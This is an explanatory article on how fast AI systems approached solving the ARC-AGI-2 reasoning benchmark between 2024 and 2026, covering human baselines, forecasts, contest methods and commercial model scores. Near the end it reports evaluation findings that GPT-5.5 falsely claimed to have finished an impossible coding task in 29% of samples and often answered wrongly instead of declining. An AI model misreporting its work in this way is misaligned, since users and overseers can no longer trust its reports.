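# How soon would ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 be solved? Forecasts and results, 2024 to 2026

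## What ARC-AGI-2 tests and what counts as solving it

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of puzzles with a scoring rule, for comparing artificial intelligence (AI) systems with one another and with people. The AI researcher François Chollet published the original set in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop in 2024, now runs the series and a yearly contest based on it. The designers look for puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the Foundation takes to mean a system that learns new things as efficiently as a person does.

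ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in March 2026. Forecasters, prediction markets, AI companies and the Foundation disagreed over how soon AI would solve them. They disagreed partly about the pace of AI and partly about what "solve" meant, since people had at least three scores in mind for ARC-AGI-2.

### The puzzles

Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. In every pair, one hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker works out the rule, receives a new input grid and has to produce the matching output. Grids run up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors, which the data files record as the digits 0 to 9. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* includes a very small task of this kind, with a slash here separating the top row from the bottom row:

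| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to fill the grid with the color of the one marked cell, so the answer is four 8s. No example contains the color 8 or marks the bottom-right corner, so copying an earlier output gives the wrong answer. Only an exact match counts, so a grid with three of its four cells correct scores zero. The test-taker has two attempts at each test grid, partly because some tasks allow more than one reasonable reading, as ARC Prize (2025) explained when it launched ARC-AGI-2.

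ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 set, used the same format with simpler rules, but it had two weaknesses. The best entry in a 2020 contest solved 20% of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. Most of the successful ones relied on brute-force search, in which a program tries combinations of simple grid operations until one fits the examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, concluded that nearly half of the hidden tasks might reward computing power and be a poor measure of reasoning. The organizers had also reused the same 100 hidden tasks in four contests and disclosed roughly 10,000 scores, each of which leaked a little information about the answers.

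For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation removed the tasks that the 2020 programs had solved and wrote new ones with larger grids, more objects and several rules at once. In one task, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, rescale the colored objects and fit each into the hole of the same shape. In another, the solver has to stack shapes to the left or right depending on the color of their outline. A third includes a key in which small rectangles with holes show what color to give every shape with the same number of holes.

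### What a failure or a success would show

The puzzles are based on Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the old. Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to whatever level of skill is needed. A fair test therefore has to use unfamiliar problems and assume very little knowledge. ARC tasks assume only what ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls core knowledge, such as knowing that objects persist, how to count and how to tell inside from outside. Small children have this knowledge, and no task requires language or facts about the world.

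The Foundation therefore concludes that an AI system that fails the test has a gap to close before it reaches general intelligence, but a system that succeeds may have other gaps.

Failing ARC-AGI-2 shows that a machine is not yet general only if ordinary people can solve the tasks without training and a general intelligence should be able to solve whatever they can. The machine must also fail because it can't do the reasoning. If it fails because it reads the grid as a long string of digits, or because the tester's budget ran out, the failure is weaker evidence that it lacks general intelligence.

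The caution about success depends on a different premise, that a system can score well and still lack abilities that people have. This could happen because grid puzzles test only some of those abilities, or because the puzzles are no longer new to the system. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how puzzles can become familiar through training. A developer has a model invent similar tasks, solve them and check the answers, then trains it on the successful reasoning and repeats the cycle, up to millions of tasks. The hidden tasks may then require very little adaptation.

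The Foundation's launch post gives a stopping point, without which an asymmetry like this could let the Foundation move the target forever. According to the post, general intelligence will have arrived when nobody can find any more tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI. Solving ARC-AGI-2 removes one collection of such tasks, so a forecast of when it will be solved is not a forecast of when general intelligence will arrive.

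### The human study

The argument from failure depends on people being able to do the puzzles, so the Foundation tested people on them. It recruited more than 400 members of the public in San Diego, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page. They worked alone at computers in a conference room, at most 34 at a time, on tasks in random order. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved.

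Between November 2024 and May 2025, as Chollet and colleagues report, 407 people made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and got 62% of them right. The median attempt lasted 2.3 minutes. Occupation, programming skill and experience with puzzles had no clear relationship with results. (The later ARC-AGI-3 paper gives an average of about 300 seconds per task, close to double the 2.7 minutes in the original paper, so the timings are best treated as rough.)

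About nine or ten people tried each task on average, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper. The revised paper gives a range of two to ten. The Foundation then discarded every task that fewer than two people had solved within two attempts. Some tasks have more than one test grid, and in this first screening, solving any one of them counted as solving the task.

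### Three finishing lines

The launch post lists an average human score of 60% on the hidden tasks that the Foundation uses to test commercial models. The benchmark's public repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2*, gives 66% for the public evaluation tasks. The Foundation says it matched the difficulty of these sets to within one percentage point, so the gap probably comes from different ways of counting rather than from the tasks. Testing also continued for some weeks after the launch post, which may have contributed. The definition of the 66% has changed too. The first version of *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) described it as the share of attempted tasks that the average person solved, while the January 2026 revision describes it as the share of attempted test grids that people solved. Averaging task by task gives 75%.

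The Foundation set the 85% prize threshold for the 2024 contest, which used ARC-AGI-1. Melanie Mitchell, in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, connects it with a New York University study in which people averaged 84%. ARC Prize at first presented 85% as average human performance on the public evaluation tasks. It soon withdrew that description, because the published studies had covered only an easier set, and called the target "somewhat arbitrary". It had considered 95% to 100%. ARC Prize kept the 85% threshold for ARC-AGI-2, although nothing in the San Diego data supports that figure in particular. The 2025 contest offered a $700,000 grand prize at that threshold, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page for 2026 keeps it as the condition for a $200,000 bonus.

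**The human panel: 100%.** This is the human score at the top of the Foundation's comparison, and it means that at least two people solved every task. It follows directly from the selection rule, because a task without two solvers never entered the benchmark. A small invented case shows how it can coexist with an average of 60%. Five people try the same five tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Score |
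|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | solved | solved | solved | – | – | 60% |
| Ben | – | solved | solved | solved | – | 60% |
| Chloe | – | – | solved | solved | solved | 60% |
| Dev | solved | – | – | solved | solved | 60% |
| Eva | solved | solved | – | – | solved | 60% |

Every task has three solvers, so the panel scores 100%, even though nobody in it scored above 60%. If ten people tried each task and exactly two solved it, the panel would still score 100%, but the average score would be 20%.

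Critics argue that the 100% figure is misleading for this reason. Readers who see it beside an AI system's score will probably assume that a competent person solves every task. The comparison with ARC-AGI-1 adds to the confusion, because the 98% listed there is the score of one person who took the whole private test. No one in San Diego could have done the same in a single session, since 120 tasks would take more than four and a half hours at the median pace. The critics also point out that a fair comparison would match the human panel with a panel of AI systems whose correct answers are pooled.

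Hard tasks can also pass the Foundation's filter by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task and ten people try it, the chance that two or more solve it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 26%. Roughly a quarter of such tasks would therefore count as solvable by ordinary people.

The Foundation instead uses the panel figure to show that people with no training can solve every task (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case for ARC-AGI-1. It gave each public task to about ten randomly assigned people online and found that, for 98.8% of the tasks, at least one person succeeded. It concluded that human intelligence can in principle carry out the reasoning the puzzles require, whatever any one person scores, and the argument from failure depends on that conclusion.

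The critics are right that 100% is not a human score in the ordinary sense, but the 60% average probably understates human ability. Testers earned $5 per solved task within a fixed time, so they had an incentive to abandon a hard puzzle and try the next one. The Foundation counted any puzzle that a person looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt, so many skipped puzzles counted as failures. An AI system that scores 70% has beaten the average tester under these conditions but still missed some puzzles that at least two members of the public solved.

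### Hidden tasks, verified scores and spending limits

A score also depends on which set of tasks is used. ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks, which range from very easy to very hard, and three evaluation sets of 120 tasks each. Anyone can download the public evaluation set. The semi-private set is hidden, but the Foundation has to send its tasks to AI companies' servers to test their models, so some of it could leak. The Foundation never sends the private set to those companies and keeps it for the final ranking in its contest on Kaggle, a data science competition website, where entries run offline.

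A verified score is one that the Foundation has measured itself on hidden tasks. Developers also publish their own scores, but they often use different tasks or prompts, and ARC Prize warns against comparing these scores directly. Under ARC Prize's current testing policy, companies must agree not to retain any test data. The Foundation runs each test once and by default gives the model no tools such as code execution or web search. It accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score for an open-source system submitted by outsiders only if the public and semi-private results are within three percentage points of each other, since a larger gap suggests that the system is overfitted to the public tasks.

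The Foundation accepts donations from AI companies whose models it tests. It says donors have no influence over testing or publication, and a panel of outside academics reviews its methods. The panel includes Mitchell, who doubts that solving ARC would be the key to general intelligence, and Todd Gureckis, who worked on H-ARC.

The leaderboard and the contest differ more in their spending limits than in their tasks. A verified run on the semi-private set may cost up to $10,000, or about $83 for each of the 120 tasks. Contest entries in 2025 had about $50 worth of computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. ARC Prize's contest page for that year also gives a looser limit of about $2.50 a task for the grand prize. Human testers cost the Foundation $17 a task, though it thinks $2 to $5 is closer to the true cost of human effort. The contest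 also bars internet access, so entries can't use commercial models that run on their owners' servers. A company's model could therefore pass 85% on the leaderboard while the contest's prize for reaching 85% went unclaimed.

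## Expectations after OpenAI's o3, and the 2025 contest

### o3 on the old puzzles and the new ones

ARC Prize (2024) held that progress toward general intelligence had stalled by June 2024, when the first ARC Prize contest opened, because every notable system was the same kind of large language model. GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model that spring, scored 5% on ARC-AGI-1. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI and the Foundation announced that a new model, o3, had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. o3 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

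The two scores came from the same model at two levels of effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these figures for the 100 semi-private tasks:

| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Text generated per task | 335,000 tokens | 57 million tokens |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
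| Estimated cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |

The costs are estimates, because this version of o3 had no public price. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that running the 400 public tasks at lower compute cost $6,677, or about $17 each. ARC Prize has since repriced the runs twice, most recently in December 2025, using the price of a later model. By all of these estimates, o3 cost more per task than the roughly $5 Chollet thought a person could be paid. The higher score passed the 85% threshold, but o3 was not eligible for the contest's prize.

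Chollet, who wrote the post, called the result a genuine breakthrough. He guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning for each puzzle, probably with a second model to judge which are promising. OpenAI had not described the method, but such a search would explain why a single puzzle could take tens of millions of tokens. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training tasks, and the Foundation had no version without that training to compare it with.

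He expected the cost of such performance to fall quickly, but he did not expect the performance to carry over to the next benchmark. Early tests suggested that ARC-AGI-2 might hold o3 below 30% even at high compute, he wrote, while a smart person would still score above 95% without training. (The San Diego testers averaged 60%.)

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, a month after ARC-AGI-2 came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that o3 scored 2.9% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting, for $2.52 a task, and 1.9% at its low setting. At the high setting it returned answers for only 15 of the 120 tasks, too few for a valid score.

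This was well under 30%, but it did not test Chollet's prediction directly, because the public o3 was a different model from the December preview. OpenAI had tuned it for chat, had not trained it directly on ARC tasks and allowed it less computing power. These changes probably explain why it scored only 53% on ARC-AGI-1. Most of the further drop from 53% to 3% came from the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, since the same model was used for both tests.

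### What people expected in 2025

Some people who doubted that general intelligence was close took the 3% as strong evidence for their view. They thought two years of progress had made models only somewhat better. They proposed watching the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard as the best available measure of how far AI still had to go, but did not predict when AI would solve the benchmark.

Others thought that forecasters generally underestimated how fast benchmark scores rise. A model that already solves 30% of a benchmark has shown that it can do that type of problem, and developers can often get most of the rest by doing more of what worked. People seem to expect slower progress because they imagine how long a human student would need to improve from 30% to 80%. On this view, it made sense to bet on faster progress than the market expected on any hard benchmark where scores were already above 10%, and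 ARC-AGI-2 looked like an obvious candidate in July 2025.

The argument was sound for commercial models, which passed 50% before the end of the year, but most of the available bets were not about those models. One person who had made the argument bought shares in a prediction market on ARC-AGI-2, then noticed that the price had not moved when a commercial model set a record. The market was about the offline contest, which commercial models could not enter.

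The forecasts with clear dates all share this limitation. The earliest comes from Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money. In mid-December 2024, days before the o3 announcement, its market *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* stood at 49%. A win required 85% on the private set, and the contest still used ARC-AGI-1, on which entries had been improving quickly. The Foundation then moved the contest to ARC-AGI-2, and nobody claimed the grand prize in 2025. So the 49% is weak evidence of what people expected for the harder puzzles. One commenter on the market had already complained that switching to a harder set would be unfair to the contestants.

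By the summer, forecasters knew which puzzles the contest used and could watch its leaderboard. Metaculus' *What will be the highest score for the "ARC Prize 2025" competition* (2025) asked what the top public score would be on 31 August. When the question closed on 1 August, the median forecast among 124 forecasters was 24%, with half the probability between 22% and 27% and a 9% chance of a score above 30%. The contest's winner scored 24.03% on the private tasks in November.

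Seventeen forecasters predicted the winning score in Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025), which ran from 18 July to 4 November. Their final forecast gave a 54% chance to a score of 20% to 30%, which was correct, a 28% chance to a score of 30% to 45%, and a 1% chance to a score of 85% or more. They made this forecast at the very end of the contest, so it shows little foresight about the pace of AI, but it does show that those who followed the contest saw almost no chance of an offline program solving ARC-AGI-2 that year.

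### How NVARC won the 2025 contest

The contest ran from 26 March to 3 November 2025 and drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (McGovern, 2025) reports that when the contest began, the methods that had won in 2024 scored only in the low single digits on the new puzzles. The winning team, NVARC, reached 24.03% at $0.20 a task. Chollet and colleagues list the ARChitects second with 16.53% and MindsAI third with 12.64%. Fourth place scored only 6.67%, so few teams had a method that worked on these puzzles.

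NVARC consisted of Ivan Sorokin and Jean-François Puget, who work at NVIDIA, the chip company. The code that NVARC published has three main parts: a pipeline for making artificial puzzles, an improved version of the ARChitects' winning program from 2024, and an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model. The entry worked roughly as follows:

1. Before submitting, the team generated a large supply of artificial puzzles in several stages. The public training tasks are too few to teach a model the variety of rules that might come up.
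2. It trained a language model on them. The model had 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a neural network learns, according to NVIDIA. That is small for a language model, and it had to be to fit the contest's computing limit.
3. During the contest run, the program trained the model further on the solved examples of the hidden puzzles. This step, test-time training, adapts the model to a rule that it may never have met before.
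4. The program then generated candidate answers and compared them. The ARChitects' method favors answers that the model rates as probable under several versions of the same puzzle, such as rotated or recolored ones.
5. Finally, it combined these answers with those of the recursive model.

Steps 3 and 4 rely on most ARC rules still holding after simple changes to the grids. For example, rotating every grid or swapping red for blue throughout doesn't change the rule "fill the grid with the color of the one marked cell." A puzzle with three examples can therefore yield hundreds of training examples, and a correct answer should remain correct in every version. A wrong answer often depends on some accident of position or color, so it tends to change from one version to another.

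The 2024 winner had also used test-time training, and NVARC's main addition was the artificial data. In January 2026, Chollet, Knoop and their coauthors concluded that closing the remaining accuracy gap between the best scores and the grand prize was mostly an engineering problem. They thought that closing the efficiency gap still required new scientific ideas.

### Two very small models

Some researchers thought they had found such an idea in a much smaller type of network. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters, about 1/150 as many as NVARC's language model. In Sapient's own tests, HRM scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. Posts about it on X drew more than 4 million views.

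HRM has two linked modules, one fast and one slow, inspired by how the brain processes information at different speeds. The fast module runs for several steps to work out details, then the slow module updates the overall plan once. After a few of these cycles, the model produces a draft answer and a signal for whether to stop. If it continues, it starts another round from its current internal state, so it can revise its draft many times.

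Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) replaces the two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, set out its procedure. It keeps three things in memory: the puzzle input *x*, the current answer *y* and a working state *z*, which acts as scratch paper. With *f* standing for the network, it does the following:

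1. Update the scratch paper from the puzzle and the current answer: *z* ← *f*(*z*, *y* + *x*). Do this six times.
2. Update the answer from the scratch paper: *y* ← *f*(*y*, *z*).
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 three times, which makes 3 × (6 + 1) = 21 uses of the network.
4. Repeat the whole round up to 16 times. During training, compare *y* with the correct answer after every round and adjust the network.

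The same small network can thus run 336 times on one puzzle. Researchers call this repeated use recursion, and it lets a model do a lot of computation with few parameters. TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and its paper won the contest's $50,000 first prize for research. TRM's ARC-AGI-2 score was a third of NVARC's but higher than those of most large language models from early 2025.

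The figure of 7 million leaves out a table of learned numbers that TRM, like HRM, uses to solve puzzles. When either model has to solve a test grid, it receives the grid and a label that identifies the puzzle, but not the puzzle's solved examples. It looks the label up in the table, where training on the solved examples has stored whatever distinguishes that puzzle's rule from the others. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, counted about 449 million numbers in each model's table, which brings the total to 456 million for TRM and 476 million for HRM.

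The method does not leak the answers, because training uses the solved examples but not the test outputs. But it means the models must train on a new puzzle's examples before they can attempt it. It also makes the models larger than they sound, although they use only a small part of the table for any one puzzle.

### Whether recursion was the cause

The Foundation tested HRM on hidden tasks in August 2025. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time to find out where the score came from.

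They first replaced the two modules with a same-sized transformer, the standard network behind language models. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, which used more computation, so the brain-inspired hierarchy contributed little.

The outer loop of repeated drafts mattered much more. A single revision raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. Most of the benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds but limited to one when answering still beat a model trained with one round by more than 15 points, so training with revisions seems to improve the network even when it answers without them.

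The Foundation also cut the training data. HRM had trained on examples from 960 tasks, including the 400 it was tested on. When trained on examples from only those 400, it scored 31%, compared with 41% for the full set. So most of the score came from fitting the test puzzles, as in test-time training, and less from general skill learned on other puzzles.

A developer who writes as mvakde showed in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that a model could do as well as HRM and TRM without any loop. The developer trained a small transformer from scratch on one consumer graphics card in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, which is level with TRM and above HRM. The model used no recursion, but like HRM and TRM it had a learned entry for each puzzle. Removing those entries lowered its score to 24%. So did giving the model each grid as a one-dimensional string,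 with no direct information about rows and columns.

Training on many puzzles together also mattered. When mvakde trained a fresh model for each puzzle, the score dropped to 20%. CompressARC, a contest entry with only 76,000 parameters that also trains on one puzzle at a time, scored about the same. This suggests that about half of the scores of HRM, TRM and the plain transformer came from learning what puzzles have in common, whether or not the model loops.

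Two further results suggest that training and voting contribute to scores. N8python reports in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints* that a transformer with 50 million parameters solved 9% of ARC-AGI-1's public tasks on its own, and 47.75% after test-time training and a vote among 128 answers to transformed versions of each puzzle. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) traced part of the score of TRM itself to a similar vote.

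*LoopViT* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. Its looped network, with 3.8 million parameters, scored 60.1% on ARC-AGI-1, well above mvakde's transformer, and 10.0% on ARC-AGI-2. However, it also trained on artificial puzzles and used test-time training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loop. Extra training helps recursive models as well. Trelis' *Tiny Recursive Model Trained on Concept ARC ARC AGI II Training* reports that TRM's score on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks rose from 8% to about 15% with twice as much training and an additional dataset.

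Glass and colleagues kept the loop but used one state and one update rule inside it, in place of TRM's two. Their version beat TRM's published scores by 5.4 points on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.5 on ARC-AGI-2, so TRM's nested design is not essential either. Neri and colleagues tried to test whether nesting matters by adding another level of it to several recursive models while holding the parameter count fixed. But their computing budget was small, and all of their models solved almost no puzzles.

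The disagreement is partly about what "loop" means. Chollet and colleagues named the refinement loop as the main theme of 2025, and mvakde objects that they drew this conclusion too early from HRM and TRM. Chollet and colleagues' definition covers any process that improves a solution step by step using feedback, including test-time training. By that definition, mvakde's transformer also has a refinement loop, since it learns from the examples in the puzzles it has to solve. The narrower claim, that a network must run repeatedly on its own output to reach these scores, is wrong, because other small networks reached the same scores without doing so. Recursion probably did help HRM and TRM make good use of few parameters.

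Small models kept improving in 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the contest's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That is higher than NVARC's winning score from the year before, though on a different set of hidden tasks, and the model was about one-fiftieth the size of NVARC's. Faisal does not describe the model's design, so the result is not evidence for or against recursion.

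## How ARC-AGI-2 was solved, late 2025 to December 2026

### The commercial models

Commercial models scored far below the contest's eventual winning score of 24% at the start of 2025 and more than twice that figure by the end of the year. In July 2025 the Foundation measured xAI's main model, Grok 4, at about 16%. xAI advertised this as nearly double the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the previous leader among commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored only about 10% in August.

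Progress sped up in November. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31%, and a preview of Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons for much longer, scored about 45%. Google cited the Deep Think score as a sign that its model could solve unfamiliar problems. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) described the most important news as both Google systems surpassing the best systems that outside developers had built specifically for ARC. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% later that month.

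Much of Deep Think's expense comes from longer reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro and its Deep Think version both solved one puzzle, but Gemini 3 Pro generated 96 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning and Deep Think generated 138,000 (ARC Prize, 2025). Longer reasoning lets a model try and check more ideas, but models at a high reasoning setting often produce it even when the puzzle doesn't need it.

In December OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9%, or 54.2% in the more expensive Pro version. These were records for a model working alone, but IntuitionLabs points out that a system from the startup Poetiq had already passed 50% on 5 December in the Foundation's tests.

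Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored about 69% in early February 2026, above the San Diego testers' average of 60%. The same month, Google announced a Foundation-verified score of 84.6% for an updated Deep Think. In launch posts quoted in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google presented the update as a tool for science, research and engineering, and listed the score alongside results on expert-level exam questions and competitive programming. The updated Deep Think turned out to run on a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which helps explain the jump from 45%.

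OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took the lead in April with 85.0%. The table shows the results for which the Foundation's reviews and *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* give a cost, along with the score of a much cheaper model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All scores are verified and come from the semi-private tasks.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
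| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's system | 54% | $31 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.0% | $1.87 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 61.4% | $0.04 |

GPT-5.5 therefore reached the 85% threshold at a price slightly below the $2 to $5 per task that the Foundation considers the true cost of human effort. It could not win the contest's prize because it runs on OpenAI's servers.

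The difference between 84.6% and 85.0% is about half a task out of 120, which is too small to matter. If the hidden tasks are like a random sample of possible ARC puzzles, a score near 85% has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 120), or about 3.3 percentage points. Results also vary from run to run. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists several public puzzles that the model solved at the high effort setting but failed at the maximum setting. Since the Foundation runs each test once, it is fair to say that a commercial model reached the 85% line between February and April 2026, but not that either model was the clear winner.

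The cost per task fell faster than scores rose. Poetiq's system scored 54% on ARC-AGI-2 at $31 a task in December 2025, and less than eight months later DeepSeek's model scored higher at 4 cents a task. The same model scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 at 2 cents a task. The Foundation estimated that OpenAI's o3 preview scored 87.5% at $4,560 a task in December 2024, so the price of roughly that performance fell about 200,000-fold in 19 months. Chollet had predicted a rapid fall in cost when he announced the o3 result.

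GPT-5.5 had a high ARC score but showed serious weaknesses on other tests. On a test of 6,000 expert-level questions, it gave a wrong answer in about 86% of the cases where it didn't know the right one, rather than giving a partial answer or declining. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* puts the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 36%. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the model before it.

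### How refinement systems raised the scores

Poetiq did not train a model of its own. It wrote software that calls an existing model many times on the same puzzle, and the Foundation created a separate leaderboard category, Model Refinements, for systems of this kind. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq's system has the model write code, runs the code and fixes the errors. Applied to one puzzle, a loop of this kind works as follows:

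1. The system shows the model the solved examples and asks for a computer program that turns each input grid into its output grid.
2. It runs the program on the example inputs and compares the results with the known outputs.
3. If any grid is wrong, it shows the model the error and asks for a corrected program.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the program reproduces every example or the system reaches a limit on attempts.
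5. It runs the finished program on the test input.
6. It does all of this several times independently and combines the answers, since the rules allow two attempts.

Checking a program against the examples can rule out a bad program but can't prove that a program is correct. In the small puzzle described earlier, the rule is to fill the grid with the color of the one marked cell. Suppose the first program instead uses the color of the top-left cell. It gets the first example right and the second wrong, because the marked cell there is in the bottom-left corner. Given the error, the model writes a new program that looks for a color in the left-hand column. This program passes all three examples, so the loop stops, but it fails the test grid, where the marked cell is on the right. Independent runs help because they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

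Poetiq's system raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and raised the cost from $0.81 to $31 a task. Over 100 tasks, it would solve 23 more puzzles for about $3,000 more, or roughly $130 per additional puzzle. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 at about $60 a task.

Jeremy Berman's system, which is a few months older, also proposes and checks solutions repeatedly, but it writes them as instructions in plain English. English can describe a rule such as "move each shape to the hole it fits" in a few words, where a program might need many lines. But a computer can't run English instructions directly, so a model has to carry them out and may make mistakes. Berman's method is evolutionary, meaning it produces many candidates, scores them on the examples and develops the better ones further. Eric Pang's system does the same with Python programs, and builds up a library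 of useful code to guide later attempts.

Imbue, an AI company, also uses evolution, but it evolves computer code instead of English. Its software keeps a population of candidate programs and has a model improve the promising ones, whereas Poetiq's loop concentrates on repairing the current program. Confluence Labs, a startup, also has models write programs and test them against the examples. Imbue reported a score of 95.1%. Confluence Labs reported 97.9%, which would leave two or three of the 120 tasks unsolved.

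Both of those scores are for the public evaluation tasks, and so is the 75% that Poetiq reported after switching to GPT-5.2. The Decoder noted that the Foundation had not yet tested this version on its semi-private tasks. Developers can adjust a system until it does well on the public tasks, without meaning to cheat, and those tasks may also have been in the underlying model's training data. The public scores therefore show that refinement can solve nearly all of a known set of ARC puzzles, but not that Imbue or Confluence Labs had beaten the verified 84.6% and 85.0% on unseen ones.

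One observer also objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to the benchmark and might not carry over to practical work. Poetiq replied that its puzzle solver was specialized but that the larger system that produced it was meant for general use. The objection is strong for the solver itself, because ARC is unusually well suited to refinement. Every puzzle comes with examples on which to test an answer, a check that many practical tasks lack. ARC Prize similarly argued that AI could already automate tasks reliably if the model had enough knowledge of the subject and the task provided feedback that a machine could verify.

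Mike Knoop, who wrote that review, expected AI companies to build general versions of these loops into their own products. Within five months, GPT-5.5 had beaten Poetiq's verified score by 31 points at about one-sixteenth of the cost, with no outside refinement. This fits Knoop's prediction but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI has disclosed little about how GPT-5.5 works. Earlier models already did something similar in their written reasoning. Knoop quotes a passage in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that its solution might violate one of the puzzle's constraints, then looked for another arrangement.

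### Whether the models had practiced

By December 2025 the Foundation believed that AI models were scoring well partly because their training had covered ARC puzzles. Its main evidence came from testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Foundation's software sends each puzzle as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or colors. Deep Think's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colors that ARC's website and tools use for those digits.

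Nothing about the digit 3 suggests green. Even a model that knew the ten ARC colors, but not which digit stood for which, would have only a 1 in 90 chance (1/10 × 1/9) of matching both digits correctly by guessing. Deep Think had almost certainly seen enough ARC data in training to recognize the format from the digits alone.

This is weaker evidence that Google trained the model to do well on ARC. The public tasks have been online since 2019, and many programs, papers and web pages reproduce them with the color code, so the training data of a model trained on a large part of the internet would include them anyway. The Foundation said that the overfitting might be happening "either incidentally or intentionally, we cannot tell", and that it did not know how much overfitting had raised scores.

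Testing on hidden tasks addresses the simplest version of the objection, that models recite memorized answers. The verified scores all come from puzzles that the Foundation has not published. The semi-private tasks could still have leaked, unlike the private ones used in the contest.

But keeping the puzzles hidden doesn't help if they closely resemble ones a model has practiced on. NVARC trained openly on artificial puzzles for the 2025 contest, while the San Diego testers had no comparable practice. By Chollet's definition of intelligence, a model that needed a lot of practice is less intelligent than a person who reached the same score with none.

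The Foundation still saw real progress in the scores. It held that reasoning models could adapt to tasks somewhat different from any in their training, as long as they knew the general subject. This seems the most reasonable interpretation, because many ARC-AGI-2 puzzles combine several rules in a way that no public puzzle does, and solving one requires more than recognizing the format. However, the scores are much better evidence of how models handle new puzzles in a familiar format than of how they handle unfamiliar problems in general. When the Foundation introduced a new format with ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best models at first scored below 1%.

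### What forecasters expected in 2026

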